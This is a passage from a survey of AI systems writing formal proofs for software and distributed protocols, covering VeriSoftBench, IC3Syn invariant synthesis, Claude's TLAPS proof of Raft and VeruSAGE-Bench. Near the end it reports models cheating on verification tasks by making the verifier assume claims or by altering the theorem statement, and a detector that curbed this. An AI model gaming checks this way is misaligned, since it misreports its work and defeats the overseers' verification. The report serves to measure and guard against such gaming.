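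AlphaProof showed that a proof checker can provide most of the feedback for training a strong prover, without human solutions to the practice problems. In principle, the same method works for any theorem in Lean, including theorems about protocols.

However, an olympiad problem comes with the exact statement to prove. Agreement is usually not inductive, so proving it requires finding a stronger invariant that is. AlphaProof's tree search would have to produce that entire invariant in a single step, and would get no feedback on it until after trying to prove that every action preserves it.

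Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on mathematics, and there appears to be no published case of it proving anything about a distributed protocol or systems code. Google DeepMind published a system for code, AlphaProof Code, in November 2026. It is a team of AI agents, so its results don't show how well the 2025 system's network and tree search would do on software.

### Software proofs and VeriSoftBench

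Olympiad problems are about numbers, functions and other objects that Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, already defines. A verification project defines its own states, messages and rules and proves its own lemmas about them, so an AI has to understand these definitions and lemmas before it can prove anything new.

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI could prove 500 theorems from 23 public Lean projects, including verified compilers, cryptographic circuits and protocols. The test left out theorems that standard Lean automation can prove. General-purpose models got eight attempts at each theorem, with up to three rounds of repair based on Lean's error messages. Each theorem was already stated, so the AI only had to supply the missing proof.

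The test had two versions. The curated version gave the AI only the definitions and lemmas relevant to the original proof, while the full version gave it as much of the project as would fit, always including the relevant parts.

| System | Solved with curated context | Solved with full project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
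| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Even the best model failed on most of the theorems when it was given all the information it needed. Theorems with long chains of definitions, each building on the one before, were especially hard. The length of the chain predicted failure better than the length of the original proof did (rank correlations with success of −0.36 and −0.25). On average, a theorem in VeriSoftBench depends directly or indirectly on about 38 items from its own project, compared with zero for problems in PutnamBench, a popular mathematics benchmark.

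For about half of the theorems that Gemini never proved, the first error Lean reported was an unknown name, usually because Gemini had referred to a lemma or definition that didn't exist.

Xin and colleagues conclude that provers tuned for mathematics transfer poorly to software. Their evidence is mostly the low score of Goedel-Prover-V2, an open 32-billion-parameter model specialized for Lean. They suggest unfamiliar definitions, long chains of dependencies, training on a different kind of problem, and too few attempts as possible reasons for the score, but they did not test which matters most.

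Aristotle, also a specialist prover, did much better. It solved 69% of a separate set of 100 tasks, compared with Gemini's 65%, so mathematical provers don't all seem to do badly on software. These tasks were easier because both systems could also see the lemmas that came earlier in the same file. When Xin and colleagues hid those lemmas and gave Gemini the standard full-project test, its score on the same tasks fell to 41%, so much of the difficulty is in working out which intermediate lemmas to prove.

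The benchmark contains few tasks about distributed protocols. Six come from Veil's own code, and the best model solved all of them. Another 21 come from the verification of Intmax, a blockchain protocol, and the best model solved only 19% even with curated context. On the two largest projects, Gemini solved only 18% of the tasks with curated context and 11% with the full project. A proof the size of Verdi's Raft would present similar problems of scale.

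*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that a system using AI agents to develop code and proof together solved 432 of the 500 theorems (86.4%). The previous best was Gemini's 205 (41.0%), with curated context. So within a year, AI has gone from usually failing to fill in a missing step in an existing Lean project to usually succeeding.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from letting them work as agents. Gemini had to write a whole proof and could revise it only three times. An agent can break a proof into lemmas, check partial work and abandon an approach that isn't working. It can also look up a lemma's name instead of guessing, which would prevent many of Gemini's errors. The way agents work clearly matters, because on four other verification benchmarks the system beat agents that used the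 same underlying model by 10% to 51%.

Memorization may also have contributed to the scores, since all 23 projects are public and Xin and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models saw some of the proofs in training. They argue that memorization alone can't explain the scores, because models fail more often on theorems with long dependency chains. But a model that had memorized mainly the simpler proofs could show the same pattern.

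Agarwal and colleagues also report results on VerKer, a set of 60 proof tasks that includes code from the Linux kernel. Their system solved 39, up from 18 for earlier systems. It left 21 unsolved, so a high score on VeriSoftBench doesn't mean that AI can fill every gap in a software proof.

### Proofs about code that people use

Benchmarks test one theorem at a time, while a verification project also has to connect its theorems to running code. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a project to verify parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two Rust codebases for cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. Their pipeline has four stages:

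1. A translator, either Aeneas or Hax, turns the Rust code into Lean functions.
2. People write the specification, either by hand or by taking a definition from a Lean library.
3. People and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs.
4. Lean's kernel checks every proof, whoever wrote it.

In February 2026 Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved two theorems that the team had stated but left unproved. Both are about a function that sets how much one round of a cryptographic protocol may shrink its data. The function returns the difference between the data's current size and its target size, or a fixed maximum, whichever is smaller.

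One theorem is that the result never exceeds the maximum. Aleph started with a small lemma that if a piece of code returns a when a < b and returns b otherwise, its result is at most b. It then went through the branches of the function and applied the lemma to the last comparison. Aleph also found that one of the theorem's assumptions was unnecessary.

The other theorem is that the result never exceeds the distance to the target. Proving it takes more care, because the integers in the code can't be negative and the subtraction fails if the target is larger than the current size. Aleph used the assumption that the current size is larger to rule out this case. The theorem covers only calls in which no further input is due, because its statement fixes that argument of the function.

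Klaus and colleagues found that the AI provers reliably handled easy steps such as case splits, simple arithmetic and routine simplification, but people still had to find the loop invariants, choose the right abstractions and write the specifications. This is discouraging for protocol proofs, because a loop invariant does the same job for a loop as an inductive invariant does for a protocol. But the evidence is limited to two finished theorems and some informal experiments from early 2026.

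Larger projects from the same year suggest that AI can do more than this. In one, AI wrote a 39,000-line proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for smart contracts. The borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The proof took about 27 working days, while Velisarios's PBFT development, which is about the same size, took about a person-year, including the framework. Line counts are a crude comparison, since AI-written proofs may be longer than necessary and the two proofs are about very different things.

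Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, 260 times the length of Verdi's Raft proof. Mathematicians had already worked out the argument, so Claude didn't have to discover it. Protocol designers often supply an informal argument too, though the one for Raft left out many details that its verifiers needed. Length alone no longer looks like a serious obstacle to AI writing protocol proofs.

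Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the formal methods company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on enormous numbers of generated inputs, so they already had small test programs. The team turned these into formal specifications. For each program, the theorem is that it exits normally on every input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

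The guarantees apply only to 239 test programs and to inputs under 64 MB, within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They don't show that a library computes the right answer. But they cover the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

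A proof about inputs of up to 64 MB can't cover each loop pass separately, so it needs loop invariants. Klaus and colleagues were still finding these by hand a few months earlier, so the 123-library project is good evidence that AI can now find many invariants for ordinary code.

It is weaker evidence about protocols. The test programs are single-threaded, so the proofs don't have to consider different orders of events. The specification also has the same form for every library and took almost no work to derive from the existing tests. For a consensus protocol, someone has to define what a decision is, what the network can do and how nodes can fail.

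The Signal project is closer to protocol verification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that their agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. A human-guided agent writes the specifications. Other agents then write the proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the approved specification.

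The proofs cover the unmodified implementation at the level of machine code. One of the proven properties is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals a device's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues say these are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

No widely deployed consensus system has a comparable proof. Signal's protocol protects a conversation from an attacker, and its security doesn't depend on a quorum of nodes agreeing. AI wrote about 6.5 million lines of the development, which people don't have to read because the kernel checks them. They do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. By comparison, IronFleet's specification of a replicated application is 85 lines long.

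## Can AI find the inductive invariants?

AI can often find inductive invariants, at least for models of protocols that tolerate crashes. In May 2026, IC3Syn, a system that combines a language model with an older search algorithm, found them for all 29 protocols in a test. But a program with no language model found invariants for 26 of the 29. The test included no protocols with Byzantine nodes.

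### Searching without a language model

No algorithm can find an invariant for every safe protocol, but since 2019 tools have found invariants automatically for some protocols. The first such tool, I4, uses a model checker to find an invariant for one small instance, then generalizes it to any number of nodes.

DuoAI, from Columbia University, relies on invariants being short. Yao, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *DuoAI*, argue that this is a reasonable bet because people have to understand a protocol in order to design it. Their example is a simple consensus protocol. Each node votes once for a leader, a node with votes from a quorum becomes leader, and a leader can decide one value. Agreement isn't inductive here until we add four facts:

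- A node that has voted for someone is marked as having voted.
- No node has voted for two different nodes.
- There is a quorum whose members have all voted for any node that is leader.
- Only leaders have decided.

DuoAI finds them as follows:

1. It simulates the protocol with different numbers of nodes and records the states that come up.
2. It arranges all formulas up to a certain size in a graph, from stronger to weaker. For example, "every node has voted for itself" leads to "some node has voted for itself", which leads to "some node has voted for some node".
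3. It tests the strongest formulas against the recorded states. If a formula is false in any of them, DuoAI moves on to the next weaker ones. The full graph for this protocol has over 35,000 formulas, and 19 candidates survive.
4. It asks a solver whether the candidates and agreement are inductive together, and weakens the candidates if they are not.

A second search runs in parallel. It starts with only the candidates that have no "there exists", which are easier for the solver, and adds a few of the others until agreement follows. If both searches fail, DuoAI allows larger formulas and starts again. In tests on 27 protocols, DuoAI solved Paxos more than 100 times faster than any other tool and was the only one to solve Multi-Paxos, Fast Paxos and Stoppable Paxos.

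*Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference* (2022) introduced Endive, which starts from the counterexamples to induction. The user supplies simple predicates such as "node i is a leader", and Endive combines them into candidate invariants. It then repeatedly adds the candidate that eliminates the most counterexamples.

*Scalable, Interpretable Distributed Protocol Verification by Inductive Proof Slicing* (Schultz, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) presents a later tool that builds the invariant one small piece at a time, and demonstrates it on almost the same consensus protocol, with 23 predicates. The tool works backwards from agreement. To show that a decision preserves agreement, it needs to consider only who is leader and who has decided what. With three nodes and two values, the protocol has 110,464 reachable states but only 10 combinations of these two variables, so the tool can test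 candidates very quickly. It finds that there is at most one leader and that only leaders decide, then looks for facts that support each of these in turn.

The weakness is that the user must include the right predicates in the pool. If the user leaves out those that describe a leader's votes, the tool can't construct the statement that every leader has votes from a quorum, and the search fails.

Other tools have different restrictions. DistAI, DuoAI's predecessor, can't find invariants that contain "there exists". SWISS searches through formulas that fit a template. IC3PO relies on nodes usually being interchangeable, so that a fact about two particular nodes suggests one about every pair. This works less well for protocols that depend on order or arithmetic. All three need models in a restricted logic, so many TLA+ models would have to be rewritten first. Basilisk, from 2025, automates proofs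 in Dafny by generating one kind of invariant, which connects a value in a node's memory to the step that put it there. The knowledge lemmas that Bythos's developers wrote by hand serve a similar purpose.

### How IC3Syn divides the problem

A language model can suggest an invariant without a template or a pool of predicates, but parts of the invariant may be wrong. *Guiding Likely Invariant Synthesis on Distributed Systems* (2025) therefore describes ways for a model to revise its answer when a direct request fails. IC3Syn prompts the model only for single clauses, which are small parts of the invariant that exclude particular states.

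The underlying algorithm is IC3, which engineers have long used to verify hardware. IC3 maintains a sequence of sets of states, called frames. Frame 0 is the set of initial states, and frame i includes every state the protocol can reach in at most i steps, usually along with many that it can't. Each frame after frame 0 starts as the set of all states that satisfy the safety property, and shrinks as IC3 adds clauses to it.

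Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, adapt this to TLA+. Their program repeats five steps:

1. **Find a bad state.** Apalache, a model checker that uses an SMT solver, looks for a state in the newest frame from which one step violates safety.
2. **Search backwards.** Apalache looks for a state in the previous frame that leads to the bad state. If there is one, the search continues from there. If it gets all the way back to frame 0, the protocol has a real bug.
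3. **Propose clauses.** If nothing in the previous frame leads to the bad state, IC3Syn can exclude it. It first tries clauses that it has already collected. If none of them works, it sends the language model the protocol and the current bad states, along with earlier clauses and whether each one held, and asks for 10 to 15 new clauses.
4. **Check the clauses.** TLC, the other TLA+ model checker, tests each clause on the reachable states of a small instance and discards any that are false. It ranks the rest by how many bad states they exclude. Apalache then checks that the clause is true initially and that a step from the previous frame preserves it.
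5. **Move the clauses forward.** Once the newest frame has no bad states left, IC3Syn adds another frame and copies into it every clause that still holds after one more step.

The program stops when two neighbouring frames are the same. Every step from a state in the first frame leads to a state in the second, so when the two are the same, no step leaves the frame. The frame is therefore an inductive invariant.

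Ordinary IC3 can do step 3 without a language model. A hardware state is a list of true-or-false values, so IC3 can exclude a bad state and then mechanically drop the values that don't matter, which excludes similar states too. TLA+ states contain sets and functions, and there is no equally simple way to generalize from one such state.

If the model's clauses all fail, IC3Syn sets the bad state aside and looks for more, because the model may spot a pattern across several bad states. If it runs out of new bad states, it adds a clause that excludes exactly those it has collected. This guarantees that the search finishes on the small instance. But such a clause only lists states of that instance, so it would be of little use in a proof that covers any number of nodes.

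### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit lets several nodes agree on whether to carry out a transaction. Every node votes, and a coordinator tells them all to commit if everyone voted yes, or to abort if a node voted no or crashed. Cao and colleagues' model has a flag that is set whenever a node votes no or crashes. Safety has three parts: no node commits if another aborts, nodes commit only if everyone voted yes, and nodes abort only if the flag is set.

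The safety property isn't inductive. Suppose node 1 has received an abort signal but the flag isn't set. No node has committed or aborted, so the state is safe, but node 1 can abort in the next step and violate the third part of the property.

The team first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant. Whenever a check failed, they sent back the counterexample and asked again. Claude made 44 attempts in ten minutes without success. Its answers had 13 to 26 clauses, and many of those were correct, but it kept including clauses that are too strong, such as

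go_abort ≠ {} ⇒ vote_yes ≠ Node.

This clause means that if the coordinator has sent an abort signal, at least one node hasn't voted yes. That can be false, because the coordinator aborts if every node votes yes and one of them then crashes.

A counterexample to the whole conjunction doesn't show how to fix this. It consists of one state that satisfies every clause and a next state that breaks one of them. Either the broken clause is false and Claude should remove it, or the first state is unreachable and Claude should add a clause to exclude it. In the crash example, the first state is the one just before the coordinator sends its signal. The protocol can reach that state, so the broken clause is false, and if Claude adds a clause to exclude the state, the new clause is false too. Cao and colleagues report that Claude went back and forth between variants.

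IC3Syn avoids this confusion because TLC tests each clause separately. IC3Syn would keep the correct clauses, discard the false one, and show the model a reachable state that violates it.

The first bad state that IC3Syn found has node 1 as the only node alive and the only one with an abort signal. Claude suggested 15 clauses, and the program chose

go_abort = {} ∨ go_abort = Node,

which means that the coordinator signals either no nodes or all of them. The program had already collected the corresponding clause about commit signals, and this excluded the next bad state without another request. More clauses were still necessary, because every node might have an abort signal while the flag isn't set. After seven rounds and only two requests to Claude, IC3Syn had an invariant with 11 clauses in addition to safety, which it automatically reduced to 8. The whole search took 171 seconds.

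This is good evidence that dividing up the problem helps a language model. However, all four symbolic tools the team tested found an invariant for two-phase commit in 30 seconds or less, so the result doesn't show that the protocol needs a language model.

### Results on 29 protocols

The test protocols include lock services, leader elections, transaction commit and several versions of consensus. Each tool had ten minutes per protocol, or two hours for the two hardest: a model of MongoDB's reconfiguration protocol and a version of Paxos.

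| Method | Protocols solved | Two-phase commit | MongoDB | Paxos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 | 171 s | 4,525 s | 1,806 s |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | 27 of 29 | 209 s | timed out | timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 of 29 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| IC3PO | 26 of 29 | 2 s | timed out | timed out |
| Endive | 24 of 28 | 30 s | timed out | not tested |
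| SWISS | 17 of 29 | 6 s | timed out | timed out |
| DistAI | 13 of 29 | 6 s | error | error |

The first three rows show that the method mattered more than the model on the six protocols that Opus 4.6 could not solve alone. Gemini 3 Flash is a weaker model, but it solved four of them inside IC3Syn.

On easier protocols, asking for the whole invariant works well and is usually faster. Opus alone was faster than IC3Syn on 19 of the 23 protocols it solved. On one consensus protocol, Opus took 11 seconds and IC3Syn took 383. A sensible tool would therefore ask for the whole invariant first and divide up the problem only if that fails.

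IC3Syn solved only three protocols that older tools did not: MongoDB's protocol, Paxos, and a model of a learning switch, a network device that remembers where to forward messages. IC3PO, an older tool, solved the other 26 and was often faster. IC3Syn does have the practical advantage of accepting ordinary TLA+ models without needing hand-picked predicates.

All of these searches used small instances, and an invariant that holds there can fail with more nodes. The team proved in TLAPS that all 29 invariants are inductive for every size, and AI agents wrote most of the proofs. One likely reason the invariants generalized is that the prompt calls for general clauses about the protocol's structure and discourages ones that only exclude a particular state.

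### MongoDB's protocol and Paxos

In MongoDB's reconfiguration protocol, a leader is called a primary, and the safety property is that each term has at most one. IC3Syn's invariant has 15 clauses in addition to safety. Eight describe single servers and were easy to find. The hardest three are about quorums, and one of them is

∀ s, t. ∀ Q ∈ QuorumsAt(s). ∃ n ∈ Q. currentTerm[n] ≥ currentTerm[t] ∨ IsNewerConfig(n, s).

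The clause means that every quorum in server s's configuration contains a server n that has reached t's term or has a newer configuration than s. Suppose t is primary in term 5 and s still has an old list of members. If every server in a quorum from that list were still in term 4 with an equally old list, they could elect s as a second primary in term 5. The clause guarantees that at least one of them refuses to vote for s. The clause is hard to infer from a bad state, which shows only a few servers with particular terms and configurations.

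Checking took most of the 4,525 seconds, and a single check could take over 400. Before writing the TLAPS proof, the team automatically removed 8 of the 15 clauses because they were redundant.

*Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference* reports that an older tool, Endive, solved this industrial reconfiguration protocol, so the claim that no older tool can solve it needs a qualification. Cao and colleagues could not reproduce the result, even with 38 hand-designed predicates. They think it depends on an expert choosing predicates that already contain much of the answer.

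DuoAI found an invariant for Paxos in 2022, before IC3Syn did. The comparison includes DuoAI's weaker predecessor, DistAI, but not DuoAI itself. Testing IC3Syn against DuoAI would show more clearly how much the language model adds on protocols that fit a decidable logic.

Claude may also have seen a suitable invariant in training, because the benchmarks are public and a TLAPS safety proof for MongoDB's protocol has existed since 2021. But Claude alone failed on this protocol even when given two hours, so it evidently couldn't just reproduce an invariant from memory.

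### Claude Code on FloodSet

Veil's developers got a good result with a much simpler method. Sergey (2026) reports in *Proofs and Intuitions* that Claude Code found most of FloodSet's invariants within minutes when told only to infer what Veil needed and to use the verifier's counterexamples.

This resembles the direct approach that failed on two-phase commit, but two differences may have helped. Veil checks each clause against each action separately, so it reports exactly which pairs fail. Claude Code is an agent, so it can change one clause, rerun the check and see the result. However, FloodSet is only one small protocol with three actions, and Sergey doesn't report a comparison with other methods.

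Cao and colleagues found that the fixed IC3 loop was more efficient than letting agents run the model checkers themselves. The agents often stopped too early, and their repeated tool calls made them slow. According to Lean's page for Veil, Veil 2.0 now has its own symbolic invariant search, the `#updr` command, so users can try both approaches on the same model.

Claude Code was less reliable at writing the FloodSet model itself. One early version put crashes and broadcasts in the same action and never let a crashing node's message reach only some of the other nodes, so all nodes agreed after the first round. An invariant for that model would be easy to find, because the model omits the partial broadcasts that FloodSet is designed to handle.

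### Full Raft and newer models

MongoDB's protocol is based on Raft, but the model that IC3Syn solved leaves out the log. Its invariant therefore only has to show that elections are safe, whereas much of the difficulty in Verdi's Raft proof came from how elections and logs depend on each other.

People have had to do more of the work of finding an invariant for a detailed model of Raft with logs. In *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition*, Schultz, Ashton and colleagues consider such a model beyond automated tools. They built the invariant by hand, using a program that showed them which lemma failed for which action and hid irrelevant variables. In *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026), Claude proves a 12-part invariant for Raft, but the invariant comes from earlier human research.

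Results with newer models provide little evidence on whether AI can find invariants. In May 2026 the TLA+ project accepted a large batch of proofs that Claude Opus 4.7 had helped write for its example specifications. Most of the proofs show that variables always have values of the right type, plus any stronger invariants the specification already defines (lemmy, 2026, *Experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and TLAPS*).

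One example does show the kind of strengthening involved. In an algorithm for detecting when a distributed computation has finished, each node counts the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged. The count goes down when an acknowledgement arrives, so type correctness alone can't rule out a negative count. The proof adds the fact that, for each connection,

unacknowledged messages sent = messages received but not yet acknowledged + acknowledgements in transit + messages in transit.

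If an acknowledgement is in transit, the count must be at least 1, so it can safely decrease. But this equation was one of the properties to prove, so Claude didn't have to come up with it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 29-protocol comparison with the much stronger models released since Opus 4.6, which might well solve some of the remaining six protocols without IC3's help. VeruSAGE, a 2025 study of agents verifying Rust systems, found that language models could not yet discover inductive invariants. Cao and colleagues cite that finding, but their own results suggest it was already too pessimistic for small protocols by the following spring.

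### Byzantine protocols

In the published examples for Byzantine protocols, people still supply the invariants. The designers of ChonkyBFT, the ZKsync blockchain's consensus protocol, wrote an invariant with 18 lemmas themselves and checked it with Apalache. *ChonkyBFT* (2025) explains that this is difficult partly because the invariant has to ensure that messages from earlier views support every new message. An inductive check starts from arbitrary states, so without such lemmas it would include states whose messages no real execution could have produced.

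In *Verifying Consensus Protocols from LLM-assisted TLA+*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model for a different task, helping to write a TLA+ model of Byzantine Reliable Broadcast. They explain that a TLA+ model that restricts the faulty nodes too much can miss attacks, while one that is too detailed has too many states to check.

The second problem would affect IC3Syn too, because TLC has to explore the reachable states of a small instance before it can reject false clauses. The smallest useful instance of a Byzantine protocol has four nodes instead of three, and the faulty node can send many more combinations of messages. TetraBFT was too large for TLC to check at that size. IC3Syn could use a smaller instance or test clauses on a sample of states, but then it would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

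## Can AI write the proof of a given protocol?

If people supply the model of a protocol and its inductive invariant, AI can prove that every step preserves the invariant, at least for abstract models of protocols that tolerate crashes. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 did this for a version of Raft. William Schultz, who ran the experiment, says that such a proof used to take a very capable graduate student months.

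### Claude's proof of Raft

In *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs*, Schultz describes giving Claude an abstract TLA+ model of Raft and a 12-lemma invariant from earlier research. TLAPS could not prove automatically that the invariant is inductive, and a model checker could test it only for a fixed number of nodes. With a few basic instructions for running TLAPS, Claude proved the lemmas one by one with little or no human help.

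For each lemma, the proof may assume that all 12 lemmas hold before a step. It must show that this one still holds afterwards, whichever action the step takes. Take the lemma that each term has at most one leader. In an abstract model of Raft, an election can be a single step in which every node in a quorum moves from an earlier term to the new leader's term. The argument for this step could go as follows:

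1. Suppose node A becomes leader in term 5, although node B is already leader in term 5.
2. Just before the election, every node in A's quorum was in a term earlier than 5.
3. By another lemma, some quorum has always reached the term of any existing leader. So just before the election, every node in some quorum was in term 5 or later.
4. The two quorums share a node, which can't have been both before term 5 and in term 5 or later.

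TLAPS needs much more detail than this. The proof has to name the two quorums and the node they share, state which variables the election changes, and cover every other action. TLAPS breaks the proof into obligations, small formulas for automatic provers. The obligations in Schultz's table total 2,559, though TLAPS settled more than 900 of them without calling another prover.

Schultz gives Claude's time for six of the lemmas:

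| Lemma | Obligations | Attempts | Claude's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each term has at most one leader | 139 | 8 | about 8 min |
| A leader has all the log entries from its own term | 182 | 4 | about 10 min |
| Logs that share an entry also share everything before it | 21 | 2 | about 4 min |
| A leader's term is at least as high as any in its log | 95 | 9 | about 15 min |
| Terms never decrease along a log | 227 | 6 | about 8 min |
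| Nodes never commit different entries at the same position | 138 | 3 | about 5 min |

The other six lemmas include the one with the most proof obligations, 640, and the one stating that a new leader has every committed entry. According to Schultz, no lemma took much more than 30 to 40 minutes. The file grew from 296 lines to about 1,720.

An inductive invariant must also hold in every initial state, but Schultz's table marks that condition "N/A". It is usually the easiest part to prove, because the logs are empty and there are no leaders yet. Without it, the result is only that Raft's steps preserve the invariant, which is slightly less than a complete safety proof.

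Comparing the 1,720 lines directly with the 50,000 lines of Verdi's Raft proof would also be misleading, because Verdi's proof covers executable code and its developers had to write out many small steps that TLAPS leaves to automatic provers.

Schultz points out that Raft is one of the best-documented consensus protocols, and that people had already verified it in other systems. Claude may therefore have known the main arguments. He still considers the result impressive, because even an experienced engineer would find it hard to turn the existing material into a correct TLAPS proof.

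AI agents also helped write TLAPS proofs for IC3Syn's 29 protocols, and memorization is a less likely explanation for these. IC3Syn generated the invariants in these proofs, so the training data is unlikely to have contained proofs of exactly the same statements. Claude Opus 4.7 did a smaller task of the same kind when it wrote a proof for the termination-detection algorithm in the TLA+ examples. According to lemmy, the proof has 408 obligations, which TLAPS checked in about 38 seconds on a laptop.

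Despite his result, Schultz thinks model checking is usually more worthwhile than proof because it is easier to automate and to repeat when the protocol changes. He is satisfied if it covers enough states. This is reasonable for an engineer who mainly wants to find bugs. But part of the case against proofs has been the effort of writing them and repairing them after each change, and Claude did that work here in minutes per lemma.

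Schultz also doubts that anyone will ever prove properties of real running systems, or care to. The proofs about Signal's unmodified code, published seven months later, are strong evidence that such proofs are possible, though not yet for a consensus system.

### A baseline from 2025

Claude could run TLAPS, read the errors and try again. In a study from the year before, *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, Barış Bayazıt, Yao Li and Xujie Si tested five language models without such feedback. Each model had one attempt at each of 579 theorems from Verdi and 187 from hs-to-coq, a project that verifies Haskell code in Rocq. The model was given the theorem's statement and had to write the whole proof at once.

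The researchers varied what the model could see. The full prompt contained everything earlier in the same file, including finished proofs, and the statements from other files that the original proof relied on. For three of the models, the success rates on Verdi were:

| Model | Full prompt | Without the earlier part of the file | Without statements from other files | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
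| GPT-4o | 30.6% | 20.2% | 29.4% | 6.6% |
| o4-mini | 29.7% | 21.4% | 30.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek Prover V2 | 28.3% | 18.7% | 27.5% | 7.3% |

The earlier part of the file clearly helped most. When the researchers removed it, they still supplied the definitions and lemmas from it that the original proof used, so the models lost mainly the neighbouring proofs, which show how Verdi's developers handle similar theorems. DeepSeek Prover V2 specialises in Lean, and its training seems to have carried over to Rocq reasonably well, though with the full prompt it did slightly worse on Verdi than GPT-4o and o4-mini.

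The best result on hs-to-coq was 51.9%, from o4-mini. In both projects, the models did far better on short proofs than on long ones, but they occasionally found a much shorter proof than the original. One Verdi theorem states that, in a network that nodes can join while it runs, a node that hasn't joined can't be on the list of failed nodes. The human proof uses induction and takes 29 tactics, but o4-mini needed only four because the previous theorem in the file already showed that every failed node had joined.

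CoqHammer, a conventional automation tool for Rocq, could find that shortcut too. Some of the longer proofs that models wrote for Verdi were identical to the originals, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. The 30% may therefore overstate how well these models could prove something new. But the models had a single attempt and saw no error messages, which is a harder test than any Rocq user faces.

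AutoRocq, a later system described in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), works more like a person does. It can search Rocq for lemmas matching a pattern, apply one tactic at a time and use the error messages to revise its plan. In one example, 48 of its 59 tactics failed, but it finished the proof in under three minutes. AutoRocq proved 30.9% of a set of lemmas about C programs, more than any of the five earlier systems in the comparison. These lemmas are about arithmetic and program states rather than protocols, so the similarity to the Verdi figure is a coincidence.

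### VeruSAGE-Bench: proofs for whole Rust systems

The largest of these tests uses Verus, which verifies Rust code with an SMT solver. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 tasks extracted from eight verified systems, including operating systems, a memory allocator and IronKV, a distributed key-value store. Each task is to prove one function or lemma. The team put the necessary code and specifications into one file and deleted every proof, but kept the statements of any helper lemmas the human proof used.

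An average task has 498 lines of specification, and the human proof adds 54 lines. The AI writes annotations that guide the solver, such as intermediate claims and calls to other lemmas. The models worked inside a general coding agent, which could run Verus as often as it liked:

| Model | Release | Solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% | $1.30 |
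| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | $13.70 |

Opus 4.5 solved 797 tasks. Agarwal and colleagues have since reported 838 with the system that also did well on VeriSoftBench, so the standard version of the test leaves little room for improvement.

Sonnet 4.5 got only about 3% of its proofs right the first time, so feedback from the verifier was essential. Yang and colleagues also built a more controlled agent, which chose among specialized procedures and fixed one error at a time. It helped the weaker models, raising o4-mini's success rate from 17% to 41%, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. Stronger models apparently did better when they could write a large part of the proof at once and then correct it.

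Memorization can't explain much of the success. One of the eight systems, an operating system called Atmosphere, was not public when Opus 4.5's training ended, and the model still solved 93% of the Atmosphere tasks. Models also completed 33 proofs in an operating system project that human experts had not yet finished.

In an early version of the study, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 7%, for example by telling Verus to assume a claim without proof or by changing the statement they were supposed to prove. When the team gave the models a program that detects such tricks, the rate fell below 1.5%. Anyone who lets an AI write proofs needs a check of this kind, because Verus will accept an assumption when told to.

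#### What happens without the helper lemmas

In 460 of the standard tasks, human experts had already split the proof into lemmas that the AI could see. Someone starting a new proof has to work out the lemmas themselves, so Yang and colleagues repeated these tasks without them. Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 71% to 57%, but Opus 4.5's fell only from 92% to 87%.

The strongest model, Opus 4.5, could therefore usually divide up a proof on its own, but without the lemmas it took about 31 minutes and $52 per task. One failed task cost more than $500. Opus 4.5 did worst on Anvil's Kubernetes controller, where the human proofs often strengthen an invariant until it becomes inductive. This fits Schultz's experiment, in which the strengthened invariant was already there.

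These prices are probably out of date. On 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) listed four models that had proved every theorem in its test of formal mathematics. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about six minutes and $0.56 per theorem. This doesn't show what a protocol proof would cost now, because mathematics problems don't come with the hundreds of lines of project-specific definitions that a protocol proof does. But the models in the published protocol experiments are no longer the best available.

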